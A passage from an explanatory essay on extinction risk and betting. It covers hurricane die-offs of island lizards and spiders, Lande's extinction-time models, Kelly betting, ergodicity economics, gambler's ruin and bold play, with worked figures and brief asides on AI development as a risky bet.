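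Rescue is impossible if no variant can grow in the new conditions. At very high doses of an antibiotic, even resistant types stop growing, so the establishment chance in the formula is zero. In some cases the variant may be too rare to find. Researchers tried and failed to select for resistance to the herbicide glyphosate in the small plant *Arabidopsis*, although they tested many natural strains and used chemicals to create extra mutations. A higher mutation rate can help. Bell describes an experiment in which two strains of *E. coli* with very high mutation rates survived antibiotic concentrations that always killed a normal strain. *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, published in 2025, studies how stress can favour such strains.

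Rescue also takes time. Dormant cells such as persisters can prolong a decline, giving useful mutations more time to appear, but a population that dies in a single generation has to rely on variants it already contains. Even those help only if their carriers survive. If a flood, fire or hurricane kills every individual, carrier or not, the expected number of rescuing lineages is zero, however large or varied the population was.

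## Island lizards struck by hurricanes

In October 1996 the ecologists David Spiller and Jonathan Losos finished counting the lizards and spiders on 19 very small islands around Great Exuma in the Bahamas. Hours later Hurricane Lili passed directly over the site, with winds of 90 knots and a storm surge (a temporary rise in the sea) of nearly five metres. They recounted the islands as soon as they could recover their boat. *Impact of a catastrophic hurricane on island populations* (Spiller, Losos and Schoener, 1998) compares each population just before and just after the storm.

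The storm came from the southwest, so Great Exuma partly sheltered the islands on its northeast side. The surge submerged the low islands on the southwest side for several hours. UC Davis' *Hurricane's Perfect Timing Brings a Scientific Bonanza* gives the main counts.

| | Sheltered islands | Exposed islands |
|---|---|---|
| Lizards lost | 34% | all |
| Spiders lost | 79% | all |
| Lizard populations that died out | none | all |
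| Spider populations that died out | 9 of 22 | all |
| Spider numbers a year later | back to the earlier level | about a third of the earlier level |
| Lizard numbers a year later | no recovery | none |

On the sheltered islands, the spider populations that survived had been larger before the storm than those that died out. On the exposed islands, size made no difference, and even populations of 140 to 190 animals disappeared.

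Both results make sense if each animal on an island dies independently with probability d, so that a population of n dies out with probability dⁿ. With the spiders' 79% losses, a population of five has a 31% chance of dying out and a population of twenty less than 1%. With the lizards' 34% losses, even a population of four has only about a 1% chance of dying out, which fits the survival of lizard populations that started with fewer than five. If d is 1, every population dies out, whatever its size.

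The same surge hit all the exposed islands, so together they are little more than one trial of a catastrophe. But the census the day before rules out the usual objection to such evidence, that the populations might have vanished earlier for some other reason.

Schoener suggested in 1983 that hurricanes explain why lizards are missing from many small Caribbean islands that would suit them. Lizards rarely cross open water, and a year after Lili none had returned to the exposed islands. Spiller and colleagues think a hurricane every 50 to 100 years is probably enough to keep most small islands without lizards.

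### Height, area and eggs

Hurricane Floyd hit the Bahamas in September 1999. Schoener, Spiller and Losos followed the brown anole, the most common lizard there, on 66 islands in the hurricane's path. *Natural restoration of the species-area relation for a lizard after a hurricane* (2001) reports that before the storm, an island's area predicted whether it had anoles better than its height did. Immediately afterwards, height was the better predictor, because every lizard had apparently died on islands lower than about three metres. After about a year, area was the better predictor again, and by 19 months anoles lived on 88% of the islands they had occupied before.

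Larger islands generally hold more lizards, so area is a rough measure of population size. Area matters most in ordinary years, but on the day of the surge only height mattered, because it determined whether the water reached the lizards.

This recovery was much faster than the one after Lili, partly because the lizards had left eggs. Two months after Floyd, researchers found only recently hatched animals on some of the flooded islands. Anole eggs can survive a flood that drowns adults, and in a laboratory test, eggs that spent up to six hours in salt water hatched as often as eggs that spent none. Floyd also came a month earlier in the year than Lili, when more eggs may still have been in the ground.

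Because some eggs survived, population size again affected whether a population died out. Before Floyd, the team had put a predator, the curly-tailed lizard, on some islands, where it cut anole numbers by about half, and left others as controls. According to *Predators increase the risk of catastrophic extinction of prey populations* (2001), no control population died out after the storm, but two-thirds of those living with the predator did. Smaller populations were probably not the whole cause, since hatchlings on predator islands also made up a smaller fraction of the population before the storm.

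Such storms are not rare in some parts of the Bahamas. Anole Annals' *The Effect Of Hurricane Sandy On Abaco, Bahamas Anole Experiments* (2013) reports that hurricanes had already ended the team's curly-tail experiments on Abaco twice, in 1998 and 2004.

### How long a larger population lasts

In Lande's model from the first section, a population grows up to a ceiling, K. He modelled catastrophes separately from individual luck and shared bad years, as sudden events that strike at random times and each remove the same fraction of the population.

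With catastrophes, as with bad years, the average time to extinction rises as a power of K if long-run growth is positive. For bad years the power is 2m/s², where m is the drift and s the fluctuation, the same quantity that appears in the ruin formula. For catastrophes, the power θ comes from a similar balance between growth and loss. Suppose a storm comes once in 50 years on average and kills 90% of the population, which otherwise grows at 6.6% a year. Then θ solves

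0.02 × (10^θ − 1) = 0.066 × θ,

which gives θ ≈ 0.30. The left side is the yearly chance of a storm multiplied by how much one storm raises the risk of ruin, and the right side is the yearly fall in that risk through growth.

The table shows average times to extinction, in years, calculated with Lande's formulas for a population that starts at its ceiling. Long-run growth is 2% a year in the first three columns of figures. The columns for bad years and storms also have the same yearly variance in log size, so they differ only in whether the losses come steadily or all at once. The last column is for a population that shrinks by 2% a year in the long run.

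| Ceiling | Individual luck only | Good and bad years | Storms that kill 90% | Long-run decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 840 | 390 | 420 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^17 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 350 |
| 10,000 | longer still | 3,700 | 2,600 | 460 |

Chance in individual births and deaths stops mattering once the population ceiling is much above a hundred. When storms are the threat, a population ten times as large lasts only about two and a half times as long. In a shrinking population, the time to extinction is roughly ln K divided by the rate of decline, where K is the ceiling, whatever the source of chance. At a decline of 2% a year, each tenfold increase in the ceiling therefore adds about 115 years. Lande notes that many threatened species have long-run growth near or below zero, and a large starting population does little to protect them.

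The consensus among biologists was that catastrophes were the worst danger to a population, followed by bad years and then individual luck. Some had concluded that under catastrophes survival time always rises only with the logarithm of population size. Lande traced that conclusion to the assumption that long-run growth is negative. If it is positive, a population of modest size can last a long time. He also thought that bad years and catastrophes could not be ranked in general.

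Later work mostly agrees with his scaling but finds catastrophes more dangerous than he did. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010) and *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) both list the exponential and power laws for populations with positive growth. *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth* (2017) found that simulated catastrophes carry a significantly higher risk of extinction than an equivalent amount of continuous fluctuation. It also found that survival time rises with a smaller power of the ceiling under catastrophes. The same is true in the table, where storms are the greater danger at a ceiling of 1,000 and even more so at 10,000.

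All these results depend on part of the population surviving each storm. With a ceiling of 10,000 and a storm every 50 years, the population lasts about 2,600 years on average if each storm kills 90%. If each storm kills 99%, long-run growth becomes negative and the average drops to about 220 years. If each storm kills everything, as the surge did on the exposed islands, the average is 50 years whatever the population's size.

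### Two islands

A population can last longer if it lives in two places. Suppose each of two islands has a 10% chance each year of losing all its lizards to storms, and lizards from one island always refill the other before the next storm season. The lizards die out only if both islands lose them in the same year. If the storms are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% a year, and the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.99 to the 50th power, about 60%. If the same storms always wipe out both islands, the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.9 to the 50th power, about 0.5%, the same as for a single island.

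Real storms fall in between. If failures on the two islands have correlation ρ, both islands fail in the same year with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing everything | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One island | 10% | 0.5% |
| Two islands, every storm shared | 10% | 0.5% |
| Two islands, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Two islands, correlation 0.1 | 1.9% | 38.3% |
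| Two islands, independent storms | 1% | 60.5% |
| Three islands, independent storms | 0.1% | 95.1% |

A correlation of only 0.1 removes more than a third of the chance of lasting 50 years. If the correlation comes from storms large enough to hit every island, adding islands helps only up to a limit. Suppose each island's 10% risk includes a 1% risk from a storm that strikes all of them at once. Two islands then have a 40% chance of lasting 50 years and three have 58%, but even a hundred islands have no more than 60.5%, the chance that no such storm occurs in that time.

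The example also overstates how easily lizards recolonise an empty island. If an empty island has only a 50% chance of being recolonised each year, a population spread across two islands with independent storms has a 32% chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly chance of recolonisation is 10%, the chance of lasting 50 years falls to about 5%. A second island therefore gives little protection to lizards that take decades to cross the water, but a good deal to spiders that arrive on the wind.

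Living on a second island may have saved the Bahama Warbler from extinction. The species is found only on Grand Bahama and Abaco, and earlier estimates had put some 2,100 of the world's roughly 3,300 Bahama Warblers on Grand Bahama. Pereira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) surveyed the species for *Distribution and habitat requirements of the Bahama Warbler Setophaga flavescens*. Fifteen months after the survey, Hurricane Dorian struck Grand Bahama with winds of 295 km/h for more than a day and may have killed every warbler there. The species survives in the south of Abaco, where much of the forest stayed standing.

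The Bahama nuthatch lived only on Grand Bahama. Surveyors saw a handful in 2018 and none in eleven days of searching in 2020. Its numbers had collapsed before Dorian, so the storm may only have finished the decline. The warbler was somewhat lucky too, since Dorian also hit Abaco.

### Differences within a population

Anole eggs survived a flood that killed the adults, so variety within one island can also provide protection. In *Courting disaster*, Ratcliff, Hawthorne and Libby (2014) studied when such variety should appear quickly and when slowly. They simulated two forms, A and B, living in separate patches. As in Libby and Ratcliff's later simulation, the forms differed only in which disasters killed them. One genotype, the fast diversifier, switched form at every division, while its rival, the slow diversifier, switched in a small fraction of births, typically one in a thousand.

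When disasters killed A or B at random, the fast diversifier always did better, because variety had no downside in this model and lacking it could be fatal. Its advantage grew fastest in small patches that disasters struck often. In a patch of 10 organisms, a slow diversifier is likely to have only one form when the next disaster comes, whereas a patch of 10,000 usually has a few of the other form.

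Ratcliff and colleagues then kept the total at a million organisms and varied the number of patches they lived in. Fast diversification gave the greatest advantage when all the organisms lived in one patch and faced the same disasters. When disasters struck many patches separately, living in different patches already spread the slow genotype's risk. Migration between patches had a similar effect.

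The result changed when each disaster had a 90% chance of killing the same form as the last one in that patch. Intermediate switching rates then did best, because most offspring inherited the form that had just survived. The fast diversifier won only if disasters covered nearly the whole population and its rival hardly ever switched.

The researchers placed 22 published cases of bet-hedging on this map. Desert plants, which face droughts that affect a whole landscape, diversify their seeds in each generation. Pathogens that change their surface molecules do so rarely, and an immune system that has learned to recognise one molecule keeps attacking it. No case contradicted the theory, but this is weak confirmation, because the researchers had to estimate the pattern of risk themselves and describe each placement as a hypothesis.

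Every disaster in the simulation leaves one of the two forms alive. If disasters killed both, fast and slow diversifiers in the same patch would die together, and variety would give no advantage.

### A hazard that reaches everything

Let h be the yearly hazard of an event that kills every member of a population wherever it lives and whatever its type. The chance of getting through a short time Δt is 1 − hΔt. Multiplying the chances for all the short intervals in T years gives

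exp(−hT).

The formula doesn't include the population's size or variety. At a hazard of 1% a year, as in the example of seeds that lose their soil, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, whether there are ten lizards or ten million. Evolutionary rescue doesn't change that chance either, because it requires survivors.

If a population also faces other dangers, exp(−hT) is the upper limit on its chance of survival. Suppose a total hazard of 1% a year consists of 0.5% from storms that kill everything and 0.5% from dangers that larger numbers or more variety could remove. Removing all of those other dangers raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 61%, and further growth or variety can't raise it any more. The same limit would apply to a group of AI developers if one developer's failure could be global.

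The chance of survival improves only if h falls or if some units move out of reach, so that the event no longer kills everything. A larger or more varied population can help indirectly, for instance by spreading to higher ground or including a new type that can live there. But a thousand more lizards below the three-metre line would not have changed the outcome of Floyd's surge for the adults.

Spiller told UC Davis that physically protected areas may be worth much more than exposed ones to an endangered species on a floodplain, and that conservation planners usually don't consider this. Pereira and colleagues recommend restoring degraded pine forest across Grand Bahama and Abaco over several decades, so that warblers have refuges spread over a wide area when a hurricane comes.

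## A favourable bet repeated many times

Unlike lizards facing a storm surge, gamblers can choose how much to risk, and the choice matters even when the odds are good. In an example popularised by the physicist Ole Peters, a player's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. The arithmetic mean growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so wealth averaged over many players grows by 5% a round. The geometric mean is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

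Suppose many people start with $100 each and toss their own coins 100 times. Their average wealth should grow to about $13,150, but the median player, who gets 50 heads and 50 tails, ends with 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and only about 14% get that many. After 1,000 tosses, about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) distinguishes the ensemble average, taken over many players at one moment, from the time average, taken over many moments in one player's life. A quantity is ergodic if the two are equal. Wealth in Peters's game is not ergodic, because the ensemble average grows while a single player's wealth shrinks. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. Its average over many players in one round is half of ln 1.5 plus half of ln 0.6, or −0.053, and one player's average over thousands of rounds will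 be nearly the same.

Sharing winnings can bring players closer to the ensemble average. If two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round, each loses only about 0.2% a round in the long run. Three players who do this gain about 1.6% a round, and ten gain about 4%. Sharing doesn't help players who all bet on the same toss, just as moving between two habitats doesn't help a population if both have bad years at the same time.

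### The Kelly stake

A player without partners can reduce the fluctuation by staking less. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth and keeps the rest in cash, her wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5f on heads and by 1 − 0.4f on tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by

(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

The gain, 0.1f, rises in proportion to the stake, but the loss from fluctuation, 0.2f², rises with its square. The gain minus the loss is highest where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4f, is zero, which gives f = 0.25. The two cancel at f = 0.5, and beyond that the player's wealth shrinks in the long run.

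| Share of wealth staked | Heads | Tails | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.005 | 1.0040 |
| 25% | 1.125 | 0.90 | 1.0125 | 1.0062 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.025 | 1.0000 |
| 75% | 1.375 | 0.70 | 1.0375 | 0.981 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.949 |

Staking a quarter of wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth, about 0.6% a round. Gamblers call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly of Bell Labs. For an even-money bet, which doubles the stake or loses it, the Kelly stake is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. Levien and colleagues derive this formula and note that staking everything each time maximises average wealth but eventually leaves the player broke with probability one. A similar calculation gives the share of its seeds that a desert plant should sprout.

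According to *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016), the wealth of a Kelly bettor eventually exceeds that of anyone using a different strategy by any multiple, with probability one. She also never reaches zero, because she never bets everything she has. Borrowing removes that protection. *Debt, Growth, and the Carbon Lock-In* (2025), a study of national debt, adds loans to Kelly's model and finds that a borrower can owe more than she has when the loan falls due. If a player borrows as much as she owns, without interest, and bets the whole sum on each toss of Peters's coin, two tails in a row leave her holding 72% of her original wealth and owing 100% of it.

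### Sixty-one people and a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people handle a bet like this. They gave 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any amount in their account on either side and would keep their final balance, up to a cap of $250. They learned about the cap only when a bet could take them to it.

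The Kelly stake was 20% of the account on heads every time. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% had about a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the real players reached it, even though Haghani and Dewey included anyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2, and a third of all players ended with less than they started with. The average payout was $91.

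Eighteen players staked their whole account on a single toss, which carries a 40% chance of losing everything when betting on heads and a 60% chance when betting on tails. Forty-one bet on tails at least once. The average stake was a sensible 15% of the account, but players tended to switch between very small and very large bets. Some raised their bets after losses. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule.

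The gap between 95% and 21% exaggerates how badly people chose. Players had time for about 300 tosses in half an hour but made only 119 on average, partly because some had already gone bust or reached the cap. By the random-walk formulas, a player who staked 20% on each of 119 tosses would reach $250 about two-thirds of the time. That is still three times the actual rate, and a lack of time does not explain why 17 people lost nearly everything on a coin they knew favoured them.

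Without a cap, betting the Kelly stake for 300 tosses would turn $25 into about $3.2 million on average, but the median result would be about $10,500. Typical wealth shrinks slightly at a stake of 40%, yet players who staked this much in Haghani and Dewey's simulations still reached the cap about 70% of the time, because large swings carried them over it at some point. A player who needs to reach a target only once has different reasons to take risks from one who has to keep growing their wealth, as the next section explains.

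### Whether growth is the right goal

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but not the advice. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011; first published in 1979), he concedes that someone who maximises average log wealth will almost surely beat him in a long game, but he would rather act on his own taste for risk.

His objection is easiest to see in expected utility theory, economists' standard account of choice under risk. Utility measures how good an amount of wealth is for a person, and the theory recommends the option with the highest average utility. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested using the square root of wealth. For a player with this utility, the best stake on Peters's coin is the f that maximises the average of √(1 + 0.5f) and √(1 − 0.4f), which is 50%. The rounds are independent, so that stake is best whether she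 plays ten rounds or ten million.

At that stake her typical wealth never grows, and after 1,000 rounds a Kelly bettor is richer than she is about 96% of the time. But her average utility has risen about 500-fold, compared with 106-fold if she had staked a quarter, because she does much better in the rare long runs of heads. She can know all this and still prefer to stake half, and playing longer gives her no reason to stake less.

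Peters and his colleagues, who call their approach ergodicity economics, think that the ensemble average should not guide a person who will live through only one history. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) proposes ranking gambles by how fast wealth grows over time, with no utility function. The ranking depends on how gains and losses accumulate. If each toss adds $50 or takes away $40 whatever the player's wealth, the time average is a gain of $5 a round, the same as the ensemble average, and a player who can cover the losses should accept. If gains and losses are percentages of her wealth, she should maximise average log wealth.

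Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend this to other ways in which wealth can grow. For each one, they look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and show that a person who maximises the average of that function makes their wealth grow fastest. They derive the utility function from a person's circumstances, whereas economists usually treat it as a fact about personality. They therefore make the testable prediction that people should appear more or less cautious when the rules by which their wealth grows change. They cite experiments that found such shifts, and a review of some 70 years of research which concluded that utility functions fitted to people's choices in one setting predict poorly in others.

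These are good reasons to take the theory seriously as a description of behaviour. Peters and Adamou also make a stronger claim, that anyone who maximises expected utility is guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodic one. Peters's own coin bet is a counterexample. A player whose utility is −1/wealth stakes about 12.5% of her wealth on each toss. Her wealth and utility both grow in the long run, though her wealth grows more slowly than a Kelly bettor's.

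Peters took the argument to a wider audience in *Nature Physics* in 2019, and the economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang defended expected utility theory there the following year. The theory does not require the average over players to equal the average over time. It assigns values to the possible results of a decision and weights them by their probabilities, which someone who will decide only once can still do. Peters and Adamou answer that the results that do not occur have no bearing on what the person will experience.

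Both sides agree that the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer if the game is long enough. They disagree about whether a person should therefore bet that way, and mathematics can't decide that. It is reasonable to prefer coming out ahead with near certainty, but also to give up some of that certainty for a small chance of a fortune. Ergodicity economics has a stronger case against people who accept Peters's coin at full stake because "the average gain is 5%", without realising that they are making this trade.

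### Smaller stakes and shorter horizons

The long run in Kelly's argument can take a very long time to arrive, and wealth fluctuates widely along the way. By the ruin formula from the first section, a player who stakes a quarter of her wealth on Peters's coin has about a 50% chance that it will fall to half its starting level at some point. Halving her stake cuts that chance to about 13% and halves the fluctuations, while growth falls only by a quarter, from 0.62% to 0.47% a round.

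Gamblers call this "fractional Kelly" betting, and several studies give it a theoretical basis. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) maximises a weighted combination of growth and its fluctuation, with the Kelly stake at one end of the weighting and no bet at the other. *Optimal Betting* (2025) calls Kelly's strategy "rather aggressive" and shows that a simple measure of risk can yield every fractional version. *A Response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's Objections* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly betting, partly because it maximises median wealth, but lists very large bets in favourable short-term situations among its bad properties.

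In *Optimal growth in an uncertain environment*, Cavallero (2023) compared two measures of a bettor's risk, the fluctuation of growth and the chance of ever falling to a bankruptcy line, and found that they gave similar results. In simulations of 100 bets on two-horse races, the random-walk formula predicted the frequency of bankruptcy well. Bankruptcy was most likely early on, as extinction is for the growing populations in the first section. If a Kelly bettor on Peters's coin ever loses half their starting money, there is a roughly two-thirds chance that it happens within the first hundred rounds.

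The case for the full Kelly stake is weaker over a short series of bets. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) extends Kelly's framework to single bets and short series, where a player has to weigh growth against risk. The review *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) reports a similar trade-off between growth and fluctuation in models of gambling and of cell populations.

Uncertainty about the odds is another reason to stake less. Peters's coin has a Kelly stake of 25% if it lands heads half the time. At 45% heads the stake falls to 2.5%, and at 55% it rises to 47.5%. A player who stakes 25%, believing the coin is fair, loses money in the long run if the true chance of heads is 47% or lower. Staking too much is also worse than staking too little, since half the Kelly amount reduces growth by about a quarter while double the amount eliminates it. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki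 (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, propose that investors instead add a financial option to the portfolio so that its growth depends less on a correct estimate.

### Losses that shrink with the stake, and losses that don't

Peters's coin never takes more than 40% of the stake. Suppose that in each round there is also a 1% chance that the whole stake disappears, and that otherwise the coin works as before. A player who stakes all her wealth every round is now certain to go broke eventually, but she can limit the loss by staking less. The stake that maximises growth falls from 25% to about 19% of her wealth, and growth falls from 0.62% to about 0.37% a round. She should stay out only if the chance of disappearance is above about 4.8%, because the bet then loses money on average.

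Now suppose that any bet, even one cent, carries a 1% chance of losing everything the player owns, including the money she didn't bet. She can't reduce this risk by betting less. Bernoulli's merchant could divide his goods among several ships, but if he sailed with them, his life would depend on a single ship. A later section treats the launch of superintelligent AI as a bet of this kind.

The average log growth of such a bet contains the term 0.01 × ln 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average is minus infinity at every stake, whatever the gains in the other 99% of cases. Not betting has an average of zero, so a growth-maximiser never bets, even if the chance of total loss is one in a billion.

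*Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) describes the same property in statistics, where researchers can measure evidence for a treatment as the winnings of a gambler who bets that it works. If they choose the measure with the highest average logarithm, its value can't fall to zero when the treatment works. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, studies growth-maximising investors and rules out a fall to zero by assuming that every asset always pays something.

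The refusal is sensible if the player would face the hazard for ever. With a hazard of 1% a round, she has only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, however fast her wealth grows.

The refusal makes less sense when the danger comes only once or shrinks over time. If the hazard is 1% in the first round and halves in every round after that, the chance of ever losing everything is only about 2% over infinitely many rounds, but the average log growth is still minus infinity. A growth-maximiser therefore treats a 2% chance of ruin the same as certain ruin, and would turn down a thousandfold gain that carried a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin. Few people could accept that rule, because they already take small risks of death for small gains, such as when they cross a road to collect a parcel.

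Staying out is also rarely free of risk. Someone who never gambles may still lose everything to war, fraud or illness. If each option has some chance of total loss, the average log growth of each is minus infinity, and the rule does not rank a risk of one in a billion above a risk of one in two. Comparing the chances of ruin first, and using growth only to break ties, would separate the two, but it would also mean giving up any amount of growth for the smallest gain in safety, including growth that would make the player safer later.

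Much of the difficulty disappears if the worst outcome still leaves the bettor with something. An example is a single chance to double one's wealth, with a small risk of falling to a low floor.

| What the player has left after the loss | Highest risk a log-utility player accepts |
|---|---|
| A thousandth of her wealth | 9.1% |
| A millionth | 4.8% |
| A billionth | 3.2% |
| Nothing | 0% |

The acceptable risk falls slowly as the floor drops, and reaches zero only when the floor does. Whitmeyer proves a related result, that a growth-maximising investor who can swap a poor return for an outside option never holds less of a risky asset than one who can't, and may hold more. Most bankrupt people have a floor, such as future wages or help from relatives. Haghani and Dewey's players had one too, since they had money besides the $25. But Samuelson's essay *Risk and Uncertainty* describes a person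 already at the minimum needed to live, for whom any loss is almost infinitely bad. Such a person might refuse every bet she could lose, however many times she could repeat it.

An extinct lineage has nothing to fall back on, but assigning a finite value to zero can cause the opposite problem, making near-certain ruin acceptable. Cramer's square-root utility assigns zero wealth a utility of zero rather than minus infinity. A player with that utility might stake half her wealth on Peters's coin each round, with an added 0.5% chance per round of losing everything. Her average utility would still grow by about 0.1% a round, so she would keep playing. After 1,000 rounds, her average utility would have more than tripled, but she would have a 99.3% chance of having nothing.

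Log utility is therefore too extreme as a guide to a single small risk of total loss, but a milder function can make near-certain ruin look attractive. A more direct approach is to limit the chance of ruin over all the rounds one plans to play, and to weigh the gains against that risk. If the limit is 5% and the hazard is 0.5% a round, the player can play ten rounds. At the Kelly stake, ten rounds would raise her typical wealth by about 6% if she survived them, and most people would not accept a 5% chance of losing everything for that.

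## A gambler with a target and a bird that must survive the night

Long-run growth is the wrong goal for a player who needs a fixed sum once. Suppose she has $50, needs $100, and can bet only on red at American roulette, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red and a win pays as much as the stake. She plays until she has $100 or nothing. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, calculates that she goes broke 99.49% of the time if she bets $1 at a time, but only 52.63% of the time if she bets all $50 at once. If she instead won 20 times in 38, she would go broke about 0.5% of the time with $1 bets and 47% of the time with the single bet.

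### Where the figures come from

Let W(z) be the chance of reaching the target from a fortune of z dollars with $1 bets, p the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p the chance of losing it. After one bet the player has either z + 1 or z − 1 dollars, so

W(z) = pW(z + 1) + qW(z − 1).

Because p + q = 1, the left side equals pW(z) + qW(z). Collecting terms gives

W(z + 1) − W(z) = (q/p) × [W(z) − W(z − 1)].

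Each extra dollar therefore adds r = q/p times as much to her chance as the dollar before it. A player with nothing has no chance, so the first dollar adds W(1), the second adds rW(1), and so on up to her fortune of S dollars. Adding up these terms, and using the fact that W equals 1 at the target of M dollars, gives

W(S) = (r^S − 1) / (r^M − 1).

When the target is double the starting sum, this simplifies to 1/(r^S + 1). At roulette r is 20/18, or 10/9, and (10/9)^50 is about 194, so the chance is about 1 in 195. Betting $10 at a time is the same as starting with 5 units and needing 10, so the exponent falls from 50 to 5.

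| Size of each bet | Average number of bets | Success at roulette odds | Success with the odds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 940 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| $2 | 411 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| $5 | 92 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| $10 | 24 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| $25 | 4 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| $50 | 1 | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The casino keeps one nineteenth of every dollar staked, on average. A player who makes 940 bets of $1 therefore loses about $49.50 on average, while a single $50 bet costs her $2.63. She must finish with either $100 or nothing, so her average final fortune in dollars is also her percentage chance of success. At unfavourable odds, the best strategy is therefore the one that stakes the least money in total. At favourable odds, she gains on average from every dollar staked, so she does best by staking as much as possible in total, which means making many small bets.

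A larger fortune hardly helps a player who makes small bets at bad odds. Betting one dollar at a time, she has a 35% chance of getting from $90 to a target of $100, and the same chance of getting from $990 to $1,000. If she doesn't win the last $10 early, her losses usually leave her too far behind to recover.

### Bold play and its conditions

Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares "timid play", in which the player always makes the minimum bet, with "bold play", in which she stakes everything she has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is smaller. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in their 1965 book of the same title that no strategy beats bold play when an even-money bet is unfavourable. With $25 and a target of $100, a bold player needs two wins in a row, which happens 22% of the time. With $1 bets, she would reach the target about once in 2,900 attempts. Small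 bets are better when the odds are favourable. The teaching site Random Services shows that the chance of success then approaches 1 as the bets get smaller, if the player can divide her money as finely as she likes.

The theorem assumes that the player can stake any amount she has and that the odds are the same at every fortune. If the table limits bets, bold play remains the best strategy when the limit is the target divided by a whole number, such as a third or a quarter of it, but not for many other limits, according to the review in Schweinsberg (2018), *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose the limit is $30, the target is $100 and the player has $49. If she stakes $30 and loses, three wins take her from $19 to $38, $68 and $98, so she needs a fourth. If she stakes $29 and loses, three wins take her from $20 to $40, $70 and $100. When wins are rare enough, that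 difference matters more than the dollar she gave up on the first bet. Schweinsberg proves that, at any unfavourable odds, if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, there are fortunes at which a slightly smaller bet is better than the one bold play prescribes.

Victor Pestien and William Sudderth found a more general rule in 1985, for a fortune that moves continuously. At each moment the player chooses among options that differ in m, the average change in her fortune per unit of time, and s², the variance of that change. If she sticks to one option, starting with x dollars and aiming for b, her chance of reaching the target before going broke is

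(1 − exp(−2ax)) / (1 − exp(−2ab)), where a = m/s².

The chance rises with a, so the best single option is the one with the highest ratio of drift to variance. Pestien and Sudderth proved that if the options change as she goes, she should still choose the highest available ratio at every level of her fortune. A roulette bet of k dollars loses k/19 dollars on average and has a variance of about k², so its ratio is about −1/(19k). Larger bets raise this ratio toward zero. With the odds reversed, the ratio is positive and smaller bets raise it.

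The drift-to-fluctuation ratio for shrinking populations uses the standard deviation instead of the variance because it applies to survival at a fixed date. Pestien and Sudderth's rule has no deadline, and a deadline can make larger bets sensible even at good odds. On the 60% coin in Haghani and Dewey's experiment, $1 bets would turn $25 into $250 more than 99.99% of the time if the player could keep tossing indefinitely. In the 300 tosses possible in half an hour, the same bets would win only $60 on average.

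All these results also assume that the player is out of danger once she reaches $100. Suppose instead that she has $50 and owes $50 at the end of every month for a year, or $600 in all. Doubling her money once would cover only the first two payments, and bold play would get her to $600 only about 6.7% of the time. Now suppose she could make the first payment with her $50 and spend the month looking for a job, with a 40% chance of finding one that would cover the rest. She should do that, even though a single bet has a 47% chance of doubling her money.

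Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* covers a milder change, in which inflation raises the target with every bet. Bold play is still the best strategy for even-money bets at unfavourable odds, since a rising target gives the player another reason to hurry. But here too, the player is safe once her fortune reaches the target.

### Food before dusk

A small bird in winter can't feed at night, so it must have enough energy by dusk to last until morning. Suppose it can feed at a steady patch or at a variable one with the same average yield. In 1981 David Stephens derived the energy budget rule, under which the bird should choose the variable patch if it expects to fall short of what it needs for the night, and the steady patch if it expects to have enough.

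Let E be the energy the bird expects to have at dusk, R the amount it requires and σ the standard deviation of the result. If the result follows a normal distribution, the chance of surviving the night is the share of a standard normal distribution below

(E − R)/σ.

A larger σ brings this number closer to zero, which moves the chance of survival closer to 50%, whether it started below or above. Suppose the bird needs 602 seeds, and σ is 10 at the steady patch and 60 at the variable one.

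| Seeds expected by dusk | Survival at the steady patch | Survival at the variable patch |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.001% | 24% |
| 602 | 50% | 50% |
| 644 | 99.999% | 76% |

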